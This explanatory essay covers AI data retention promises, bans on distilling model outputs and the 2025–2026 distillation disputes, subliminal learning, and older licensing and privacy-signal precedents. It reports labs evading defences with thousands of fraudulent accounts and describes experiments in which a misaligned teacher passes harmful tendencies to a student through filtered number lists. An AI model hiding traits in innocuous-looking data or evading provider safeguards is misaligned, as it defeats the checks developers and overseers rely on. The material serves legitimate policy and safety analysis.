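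OpenAI's promise of zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. The promise doesn't cover features that need storage, such as fine-tuning and saved conversations. OpenAI may also keep an encrypted cache of a prompt's keys and values for up to 24 hours so that it can answer repeated prompts faster. Only approved business customers can get zero retention, so it isn't available to the patient at home.

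In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from many of the customers who had it. It now keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default on its most capable models, which it calls "covered". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one works. Staff may read the text only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the purpose was never training.

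Both companies have since moved towards having customers keep the logs. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the content, automated systems look for patterns across it, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar system in September and is phasing it in, while offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on some covered models. These designs are an improvement for a hospital or a bank. Still, the meaning of "zero data retention" has changed, though in a fairly benign way. It used to mean that the text was gone, and now it means that the customer holds the copy while the provider's software reads it.

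A customer can check some of this, because access to the customer's own storage leaves a record there. Checking what happens on the provider's servers takes special hardware. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone. Apple publishes the server software and records a fingerprint of each version in a public log. A chip in the server signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it is running. The phone checks this statement against the log and encrypts the request so that only a server running listed software can read it. The software deletes the request after answering. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

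Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to read that program and confirm that it saves nothing, and everyone has to trust the chip. Attestation also can't show why data is saved, because software that writes letters to a disk looks the same whether the company wants them for detecting fraud or for next year's training run. For the clinic, attestation would cover the model provider's servers but not the copies held by the clinic's booking supplier.

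### How a promise changes

Even a clear promise lasts only as long as the terms that contain it. In an archived version of its consumer terms, Anthropic promised not to train on users' non-public material, with exceptions for feedback and flagged content. Anthropic had trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, but in August 2025 it changed its terms to allow training unless users turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Its help page now says that it trains on chats if "you choose to allow" it, which suggests an opt-in although the setting is an opt-out.

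Microsoft made a similar change for its consumer products. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, it said it would start training on data from Copilot, Bing and its news service, and gave people at least 15 days to opt out after telling them how. It added that it would "always ask first", although an opt-out counts people who don't respond as having agreed. Microsoft did not change the terms for business customers, and it held back the change in the European Economic Area.

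Both companies announced their plans. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was more worried about companies that don't. In a February 2024 blog post, its staff warned that a company might break the law if it quietly and retroactively changed its terms so that it could use people's data for AI training. The post created no new rule. Under its reasoning, the old promise would still apply to data that people had already handed over, but the company could offer worse terms for data collected later.

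Business customers can lock in more of their terms because they sign contracts, but a contract may cover a product that falls behind newer ones. Customers with zero retention can keep those terms on Anthropic's older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that come with the newer terms, starting with the two it released in June. A clinic that insisted on its original deal would lose access to the best models unless it qualified for the temporary exception, which Anthropic may withdraw.

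Since July 2026, an amendment to Connecticut's privacy law has required covered companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Consumers can now look for that disclosure instead of inferring the answer from a list of purposes. The disclosure requirement doesn't make companies get consent, though, and it covers only large language models, so a company that trained a small fraud detector on customers' messages could truthfully answer no. Reward models are a harder case. Many are themselves modified language models, so a company that trains one on rated chats ought to answer yes. But a company that uses a simpler scoring model to tune its chatbot could argue that it never trained a large language model on the chats.

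## Do bans on reusing model outputs hold against distillation?

AI companies also ask their business customers to promise not to use their services for certain kinds of training. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, bar customers from using the service to train competing models. The ban targets distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It works only if the parties agree on what "competing" and "output" mean and the company can find out who has broken it.

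### How one model learns from another

Suppose the clinic's supplier wants a small model that sorts patients' messages into bookings, cancellations and complaints. Its engineers invent 10,000 messages and have a large model, called the teacher, label each one. They save the labels and train the small model, called the student, to give the same ones.

The student can learn more from each message if the teacher also reveals its probabilities. For "I can't make Thursday, could I come on Friday?", the teacher might give 0.7 to booking, 0.25 to cancellation and 0.05 to complaint. The label "booking" alone would hide the fact that the message is partly a cancellation. The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

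```
KL = Σ T(i) × ln( T(i) / S(i) )
```

T(i) and S(i) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to option i. If the student starts at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.39 − 0.05 − 0.09, or about 0.26. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the divergence, which falls to about 0.02 when the student's probabilities reach 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. Distilling a language model repeats this for every token, with many thousands of options instead of three.

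Companies that sell access to closed models rarely reveal full probabilities, so outsiders mostly train on the text of the answers. They can also have the closed model score their own model's attempts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, uses "distillation" for all of these methods.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example of distillation in January 2025 with its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had R1 write worked solutions and trained six smaller "student" models on about 800,000 examples. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by trial and error, without a teacher, it scored only 47.0%, below the 55.5% of a student with seven billion parameters.

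DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. Both use the same technique but differ in whether the teacher model's owner agreed.

### What the contracts and licences restrict

Anthropic and OpenAI both state in their business contracts that the customer owns the outputs, but a customer can still have promised not to train certain models on them. The table compares these contracts with licences for models that people can download.

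| Terms | Rule on training other models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's business contract (May 2025) | No use of output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, apart from a "Permitted Exception" |
| Anthropic's commercial terms | No use of the service to build a competing product, including a competing model, or to help someone else do so |
| Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences | No use of the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model |
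| Meta's licences since Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Allowed, but the name of any model a developer distributes must begin with "Llama" |
| OpenRAIL licences | Allowed, but a list of banned uses, such as certain kinds of discrimination, carries over to the new model |
| DeepSeek's licence for R1 | Allowed, and DeepSeek expressly mentions distillation |

Meta replaced a ban that it could hardly check with a duty to put "Llama" in the names of models trained on Llama's answers, which leaves visible evidence when developers comply. Developers can still easily evade the duty by leaving the name out, because outsiders can't see what a company's engineers trained a model on. The duty also applies only to models that developers distribute or make available, so a company can give any name to a model it keeps to itself.

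The OpenRAIL licences, which many open image and language models have used, describe distillation most closely. They count a model as a derivative if it was made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" of the original, with the aim of making it perform similarly. Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models contain a similar definition. This wording would cover new techniques for transferring behaviour, but a developer who wanted only one skill could argue that the new model was never meant to perform like the original.

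### A classifier, a benchmark and a borrowed model

The supplier's message sorter is harmless, but its legal status depends on whose model labelled the messages. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed customters to train models that classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models. The supplier could therefore use the sorter in its own office. If it put the sorter into software for other clinics, the exception would no longer apply, and the parties would have to decide whether a message sorter "competes" with a company whose chatbot can also sort messages.

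Anthropic's ban on competing products might not cover the sorter. But Anthropic's separate Usage Policy forbids training an AI model on outputs without prior permission, according to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026). Under that wording, the supplier needs permission even if the sorter competes with nobody.

The meaning of "competing" is also likely to change, because it depends on the provider's own products. Anthropic has released ready-made agents and plugins for financial services, so a company that had already built banking software on Claude may now be a competitor, even if its software hasn't changed. The same could happen to the clinic's supplier if Anthropic released a booking assistant for clinics. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it concerns competing models, while Anthropic's covers any competing product or service.

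Benchmarks cause a different problem, because running them may be mistaken for distillation. On 24 November 2026 an anonymous poster on Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude. The poster said that the company trained no models, but that Anthropic had accused it of distillation and given it 24 hours to respond. The suspected cause was a set of automated tests that the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings. KIberblick stresses that nothing supports this account, and Anthropic had not commented by 26 November.

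Even if the story is invented, the confusion is plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signs of distillation as huge volumes in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training. A company that sends the same 5,000 test questions after every update produces a similar pattern. The difference is what the company does with the answers, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken them, and require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. In practice, the customer may therefore have to prove that it did not train a model on the answers.

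The third case is an open model derived from two companies' models. DeepSeek made some of its R1 students from Meta's Llama models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. If R1 learned partly from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI suspects, a small company that downloads this student gets a model two steps removed from ChatGPT. The company must follow Meta's licence because the model contains modified Llama parameters, and it has DeepSeek's permission to use the model. It has no contract with OpenAI about R1's training data.

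OpenAI could accuse DeepSeek of breaking its terms, but someone who downloads DeepSeek's model has made no promise to OpenAI by doing so. OpenAI's business contract doesn't treat responses generated for other users as the customer's output. A clause covering every model trained on outputs, directly or through other models, would close this gap. But it would be far too broad, because the web is full of AI-written text and almost any new language model has learned something from an older one.

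### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

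DeepSeek's researchers had already answered part of this in September 2025, when *Nature* published their R1 paper. They denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Their denial answers the charge of deliberate copying for R1 but has little bearing on the accounts that OpenAI described later.

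On 23 February Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for "over 16 million" exchanges. Its figures for the individual laboratories add up to about 16.55 million.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the laboratory sought, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of tools |
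| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, graded answers and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |

The average is roughly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could generate that many in a few weeks, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. It attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from partners who had seen the same actors. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Such a shift is hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic's post describes the evidence without publishing the logs.

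Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges and yet makes some of China's most powerful models, so distillation may matter less than the companies suggest. The comparison is useful, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are not trivial. DeepSeek trained its own six student models on about 800,000 examples, and a grade from Claude could guide training without supplying any text to copy. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the laboratories' models improved.

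In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026), about 1.7 times the February total for all three laboratories.

The US government has mostly taken the companies' side. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting models and authorise sanctions against them. In a memo the next day, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

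The September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), did name companies. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, so neither could have trained the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for free download under a permissive licence.

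Chinese sources better support the general accusation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). However, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026).

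*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the laboratories on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, had argued for considering such measures. Anthropic meanwhile turned to technical barriers. One stops customers from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited sources who described the distillation crackdown and new chip restrictions as a threat to Chinese model development. Barriers may therefore be having some effect, though it is hard to separate from the effect of the chip restrictions.

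### Can the companies enforce these bans, and should they?

Sokhansanj reviews the laws a company might use against a distiller and finds that most fit badly. Under US law an AI system cannot be an author, so the company has no copyright in its model's ordinary answers. Patents cover inventions, which a student model does not copy by learning from text. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but any account holder can see these answers. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) also questions whether learning from such outputs can be copyright infringement.

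Computer fraud law is more promising for the companies, but only against false accounts and similar tricks. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the federal computer fraud statute. The test is whether someone entered a part of the system that was closed to them, whatever their purpose. A laboratory that returns under a false identity after a ban could be liable for that access, while a customer who openly buys access and secretly trains a rival model has probably only breached a contract.

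Contracts are hard to enforce against someone who keeps changing names. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those it closed. Tom Uren is pessimistic about stopping distillation in his July article, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Stronger defences can also harm honest customers. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A company whose benchmark tests looked suspicious could then receive worse answers without knowing it, and might blame its own software.

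Critics also object that the companies want protection from something they do to others. On 1 September the US Justice Department argued in OpenAI's copyright dispute with *The New York Times* that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The advisory on distillation came eight days later. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington can't consistently take both positions. AI companies also distil one another. During his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had done some of this with OpenAI's models and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

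The two government positions can be reconciled in law, because fair use is a defence to a copyright claim and doesn't excuse fake accounts or a broken contract. A newspaper that puts its articles behind a login can also hold subscribers to its terms, but most of the text that trained these models came from open web pages, whose owners had no such contract with the AI companies. An AI company sells its answers to account holders, so it can set conditions that the regional newspaper could not set without giving up its place in search results.

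Anthropic's reply is about safety as well as money. It argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or launch cyberattacks. That concern is serious, but a ban on competing models is a strange way to address it, because it would forbid a careful competitor from distilling Claude and allow a careless company in another business to do so, unless the Usage Policy stopped it. Sokhansanj wants a government institute to test whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities or strips away safeguards before Congress creates stronger rights.

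### From the newspaper's article to a second model

Suppose the regional newspaper refuses training but allows AI answers through the AIPREF category for feeding a work to a generative model. A reader asks an assistant about the pool, and the assistant reads the article and answers, "The pool reopens on 12 May after repairs to the roof." The company that runs the assistant has respected both preferences. A second company collects thousands of such answers and trains its own model on them. That model can give the reopening date, although its developer never visited the newspaper's site.

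The answers may even be better training material than the article. Zweiger and colleagues found that the model they tested learned more when they added implications drawn from a passage, and an assistant that answers hundreds of readers' questions produces similar restatements as a by-product.

| Rule | Does it stop the second company? |
|---|---|
| The newspaper's robots.txt entries | No, because the company never crawls the newspaper's site |
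| The newspaper's AIPREF preference | Probably not, because it concerns the article and the answer is a new text |
| The first company's terms on outputs | Yes, if the second company is a customer and its model competes, but only the first company can enforce them |
| The UK's requirement for Google | No, because it binds only Google |
| Copyright and the EU press publishers' right | Only if the answers reproduce the article's expression, since the facts are free |
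| The GDPR | Partly, if the answers contain personal data, because the second company then needs its own legal basis |

The most direct ban is the AI company's own, and the company can waive it or license the answers for a fee. The ban does not apply when the company trains a smaller model on its own assistant's answers, a common way to make a cheaper version. The newspaper could then argue that the company used the article for training in two steps. This argument is strongest when one company planned both steps and weakest when the second company got the answers from a public forum.

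Personal data is better protected against distillation because the GDPR covers information about a person however it is worded. If a newspaper reports on a trial and an assistant names the defendant, another company that trains on the answer is processing the defendant's data, as the assistant's developer did. The law still has to be enforced, and the defendant will rarely know that the other company exists.

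### Traits that pass through meaningless data

A rule could address these transfers by requiring inspection of the training data, for example to remove answers that mention the pool or a patient's name. That works for facts that appear in the text, but experiments on *subliminal learning* show that a model can also pick up a trait that the text never mentions.

In the original 2025 paper, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only numbers in the expected format and fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model, GPT-4.1 nano, on the lists. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. In another test, the teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful answers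 to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. For any input, let J list how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, and one training step that reduces this gap changes the student's parameters by

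```
student's change = η Jᵀ(JΔ)
```

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two parameters, the first of which controls a liking for owls. The teacher's parameters then change by Δ = (0.1, 0), and the gradient of the output on some list of numbers is J = (1, 2). The gap between their outputs is JΔ = 0.1, so a training step with learning rate η = 0.1 changes the student's parameters by (0.01, 0.02), which slightly raises its liking for owls even though the input was about numbers. The overlap between the two changes is η(JΔ)², which can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher overall. If the student starts with different parameters, training it to close the same output gap no longer moves it towards the teacher's trait.

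Follow-up work has made the effect look more fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with one of Google's Gemma models, but small changes, such as rephrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters, a common shortcut for fine-tuning. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the experiments on its models can't easily settle this. If the attribution is right, developers who fine-tune all of a model's parameters have less to worry about, but many use adapters because they are cheaper.

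The effect probably matters little in the disputes over Claude, since the accused laboratories generally build on their own base models. It matters more when a company distils its own models, or when developers share an open base model. The traits transferred in these experiments were preferences and general tendencies, which is weak evidence that a patient's name or diagnosis could transfer the same way.

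Under a rule based only on the content of data, the number lists would still count as harmless. Terms that define an output by its source work better, because they cover a list of numbers from Claude as well as an essay. To check for hidden traits, a regulator would need to know which model wrote the data and which base model the student started from. If the clinic's supplier trained on invented messages to protect patients, the clinic should ask whether the model that wrote them had been fine-tuned on real messages.

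## How did earlier permissions fare when the technology changed?

Most AI companies' terms, and the web signals addressed to those companies, are only a few years old, so nobody knows how well they will hold up as the technology changes. Older permissions have already been tested this way. Videocassettes raised the question of whether existing film licences covered them, and e-books did the same for book contracts. Web standards bodies also tried twice to put privacy choices into code.

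### A song, a ballet score and eight books

In 1969 Herbert Cohen, who owned the song "Merry-Go-Round", licensed it for the film *Medium Cool*. The producer could record it "in any manner, medium, form or language", but could show the film only in theatres and similar public places and "by means of television". Paramount later acquired the film and sold about 2,725 videocassettes of it for $69,024.

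In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, Hug (1988), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the western states, held that the licence did not cover the cassettes. Paramount had argued that people watch a cassette on a television set. Hug answered that television depends on a network or station that decides what to show, while the owner of a cassette decides alone. He gave more weight to the fact that home video recorders were unknown in 1969. Cohen could not have expected them, and the producer could not have paid for cassette rights. The licence also reserved to Cohen every right he had not granted, and Hug thought that copyright law's purpose of encouraging authors supported the same result.

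The other leading case went back to 1939, when Igor Stravinsky let Disney use *The Rite of Spring* in a film for $6,000. Disney could record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for one motion picture, which became *Fantasia*. The 1991 video release brought in more than $360 million, and the music publisher that had acquired Stravinsky's rights sued Disney.

In *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company*, the federal appeals court in New York held that Stravinsky's licence to Disney for a "motion picture" was more reasonably read to include video than to exclude it (Leval, 1998). Leval wrote that if Stravinsky wanted to keep future markets for himself, he should have negotiated an exception. He said this approach favours neither side, because whoever wants to depart from the more reasonable reading has to bargain for it. He also mentioned evidence that a small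 market for watching feature films at home existed by 1939. Disney did not win outright, because another clause tied its rights to performances in theatres licensed by a performing rights society, and Leval ordered a trial on what that clause meant.

The two licences had nearly the same words about recording, and both reserved all other rights to the owner. Hug read that reservation as excluding uses unknown at the time. Leval dismissed it as a truism, since an owner always keeps what he has not given away. Cohen's licence listed the ways of showing the film, which explains part of the difference between the two readings, but the judges also disagreed about how to apply an old contract to a use nobody had considered when it was made.

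The method used for *Fantasia* led to the opposite result for books. Between 1961 and 1982, William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker granted publishers the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". In 2001, a start-up called Rosetta Books, which had signed up the authors, began selling eight of their books as e-books. Random House, which held the older contracts, asked for an injunction the next day.

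In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC* (2001), Judge Stein refused to read the right to publish "in book form" as covering e-books. The contracts granted rights to book-club, reprint and Braille editions separately, which would have been pointless if "book form" already meant any complete copy of the text. Stein also regarded e-books as a separate medium, because they need software and let readers search the text. Judge Leval had worried that narrow readings would discourage film companies from trying new technology, but Stein replied that start-ups were as likely as established publishers to develop it.

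His ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. The appeals court upheld it in 2002 without deciding who was right, and the parties settled before developing a full factual record, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Random House Suit Brings Renewed Push for E-Book Rights in Older Contracts* (2012).

Some of the contracts did mention future technology. Vonnegut's let the publisher license "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed". Random House relied on such wording, but Stein read it as covering only new kinds of photocopying. Adding "by any method now known or later invented" to a ban on AI training would have a similar limit. It would help with adapters but not with retrieval, because the phrase extends only the category it is attached to, in this case training.

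A similar phrase covered a later technology when it was attached to the right category. In *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP* (2014), the Southern District of New York ruled for HarperCollins over a rival's e-book of the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*. The contract dated from 1971, when no market for e-books existed. The court relied on the contract's reference to technologies "now known or hereafter invented", according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins Makes a Costly Stand on E-Book Royalties in Open Road Litigation*. However, the same paragraph of the contract, quoted more fully in Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules for HarperCollins in Open Road E-Book Dispute*, barred the publisher from licensing such uses without the author's written consent.

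### Who has to come back and negotiate

Under the German Copyright Act, in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, a grant that does not name the types of use extends only as far as the purpose both parties had in mind. If a freelance photographer lets a regional newspaper use a picture of a swimming pool for its report on the reopening, the newspaper can print the picture with that report, but it would struggle to argue that the deal covered selling it as a poster.

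The Act treats unknown types of use separately. Until 2008, an author could not validly grant rights to them. Now an author can, but only in writing, and can usually revoke the grant until three months after the company sends notice that it is about to begin the new use. The company must also pay separately for that use, and authors cannot waive these rights in advance. A similar scheme covers contracts signed between 1966 and 2008. If the author granted all the essential rights exclusively and without limits of place or time, the company also gets the later uses unless the author objects.

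Under these rules the company has to contact the author, but the author's silence counts as agreement. Anthropic and Microsoft also gave notice and then let users opt out when they changed their consumer terms. Unlike those users, German authors are entitled to payment for the new use.

French law is stricter at signing. French Business Law's *Article L131-3* requires the contract to mention each right separately and limit its use by extent, purpose, place and duration. A clause covering unforeseeable forms of exploitation must be express and give the author a share of the resulting profits, according to French Business Law's *Article L131-5-3 of the French Intellectual Property Code*.

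| Approach | A use nobody knew about when they signed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hug | Excluded, unless the contract looks ahead to new methods | The company must ask and pay |
| Leval | Included if the words more reasonably cover it | The author must negotiate an exception before signing |
| German law | Included only by a written grant, with separate payment | The company must give notice, and the author must then object in time |
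| French law | Included only by an express clause with a share of profits | The company must secure the clause before signing |

Suppose that in 2012 the newspaper licensed its archive to a press database company, which could "display the articles in any electronic form". The company now wants an AI assistant to answer subscribers' questions using the articles. Under Leval's approach, it would argue that an answer displays the article's content, so the newspaper should have excluded such answers in 2012. The newspaper would reply that a freshly written sentence doesn't display an article. Under Hug's approach, the company would probably have to ask the newspaper for permission first, because neither side was thinking of such assistants in 2012.

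Both defaults have drawbacks. If the company must always ask, one refusal can keep a work off the market. Los Angeles Times' *Video Rights Ruling a Thorn for Hollywood* reported at the time of the Cohen ruling that dozens of films, including *Bringing Up Baby*, were already missing from video because of rights disputes or refusals to sign. About 20,000 films were available, so the blockage was small. If the author must anticipate every use, the work reaches the public, but the author may get nothing from it. Leval admitted that this was "not an altogether happy solution". A fixed default also prevents fewer disputes than one might hope. Cohen's lawyer expected music publishers to re-examine their contracts from the 1950s onward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Movie Artists May Cash In on Videotapes*.

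AI has already led GEMA, a large German organisation that manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers, to update the permissions it gets from them. GEMA sued over a chatbot that reproduced song lyrics. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich regional court's judgment, records that GEMA changed its standard mandate in May 2022 so that it could reserve works against text and data mining. In late 2024 it also signed special agreements for the nine lyrics in dispute.

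GEMA did the same for six songs in its case against the music generator Suno, which LG München I (2026) largely decided in its favour. The new agreements cover use in AI systems, "in particular" training, fine-tuning, the processing of context information, and output. GEMA maintained that its old mandates already covered these uses and that the new agreements only removed doubt. It still needed signatures from the son of one dead songwriter and from the daughter and former manager of another composer. One co-composer has no supplementary agreement. This was a lot of work for six songs, and doing the same for GEMA's vastly larger repertoire would take far more.

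### Twelve purposes that a browser could read

Stravinsky and Disney at least had a contract. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made a standard in April 2002, addressed people who never negotiate. A website published its data practices in code, and the visitor's browser compared them with the visitor's settings. The short form travelled with a cookie, the small file that a site stores in a browser:

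```
P3P: CP="CUR ADM DEV TAI OUR"
```

CUR meant that the site used the data to complete the activity for which the visitor gave it. ADM covered running the site, DEV research and development, and TAI tailoring the page during a single visit. OUR described recipients instead of purposes and meant that only the site and its agents received the data.

P3P had twelve purposes in all. Besides those four, it had separate purposes for analysing visitors and for making decisions about them, each in one version for pseudonymous visitors and another for identified ones. The rest were marketing contact, telemarketing, historical preservation and "other", which required an explanation in ordinary language. The list fits the clinic's assistant fairly well, though nobody designed it for language models.

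| What the clinic's supplier does | Closest P3P purpose |
|---|---|
| Uses a message to book the appointment it asks for | Completing the activity |
| Adapts its replies during one chat and keeps nothing | One-time tailoring |
| Remembers a patient's free times and acts on them in June | Decisions about an identified person |
| Fine-tunes a model for other clinics | Research and development |

P3P's list separates use during one visit from a lasting profile, which is roughly the difference between context and agent memory. It handles fine-tuning less well, because "research and development" covered both a better menu and a model that other clinics would use. The first purpose could also be stretched, just as "providing the service" can. These defects are not why P3P failed.

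The main problem with P3P, a standard format for websites to declare their privacy practices, was that many declarations were unreliable. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, blocked many third-party cookies that lacked a satisfactory short policy in this format, so companies had a reason to publish whatever text the browser would accept. *Token Attempt* (2010), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, found errors in the short policies of 11,176 of the 33,139 websites it covered, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy, which others had recommended as a way around the blocking. Some errors were only typing mistakes. Internet Explorer's default settings let the cookies through in 98% of the invalid cases.

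Google's policy was a sentence beginning "This is not a P3P policy!" The browser ignored words it did not recognise, so it found no reason to reject the cookie. Microsoft complained publicly about this in 2012, and Google answered that Microsoft's system was impractical for modern web features. Both companies had a point, but rewording the twelve purposes would not have fixed the system, because a site could get its cookies accepted more easily with a meaningless policy than with an honest one. The W3C formally retired P3P in 2018.

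### Do Not Track

Do Not Track had a single setting. The browser sent "DNT: 1" with each request, and the site was supposed to stop tracking the visitor. In 2011 the W3C formed a group to define what that required.

The group argued for years about what counted as tracking. Advertising companies mostly wanted the signal to stop targeted advertisements but not the collection of data for purposes such as market research and measuring their campaigns. Privacy advocates thought that collecting a person's browsing history across sites was itself tracking, whatever the company did with it. Members also argued about exceptions for security and billing, and about which companies counted as part of the site a person had chosen to visit. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the main industry body involved, walked out in September 2013.

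In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that the signal would no longer express the user's own choice. AI opt-outs that hosting platforms insert for their customers have the same problem. The advertisers' objection was reasonable, but it also gave companies a convenient excuse to ignore the signal. Yahoo, which had honoured it, stopped in 2014, complaining that no effective common standard had emerged.

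The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where it arose. By 2015 the specification containing this definition was nearly finished, but few companies adopted it, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 for lack of deployment. This suggests that a missing definition had not been the main obstacle to adoption.

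Global Privacy Control, a later signal launched in 2020, is a better comparison. It also sends a single setting from the browser, but California's privacy rules require the businesses they cover to treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's personal information. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, which included ignoring the signal. Because the law supplied both the definition and the penalty, the comparison cannot show that wording does not matter. It does suggest that disputes over wording last longer when nobody has to act on the answer. That is mildly discouraging for AIPREF, whose members have argued about "training" and "search" since 2025.

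### A list that people still use

Researchers who study human genomes have a shared list of purposes that works. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, adopted this list, called the Data Use Ontology, in 2019. It has around two dozen codes and builds on consent labels that genomic databases already used. Lawson and colleagues reported in 2021 that archives had applied it to more than 200,000 datasets.

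Each dataset gets a main permission, and its managers can add conditions:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GRU | Any general research |
| HMB | Health, medical or biomedical research, but not the study of ancestry |
| DS | Research on a named disease |
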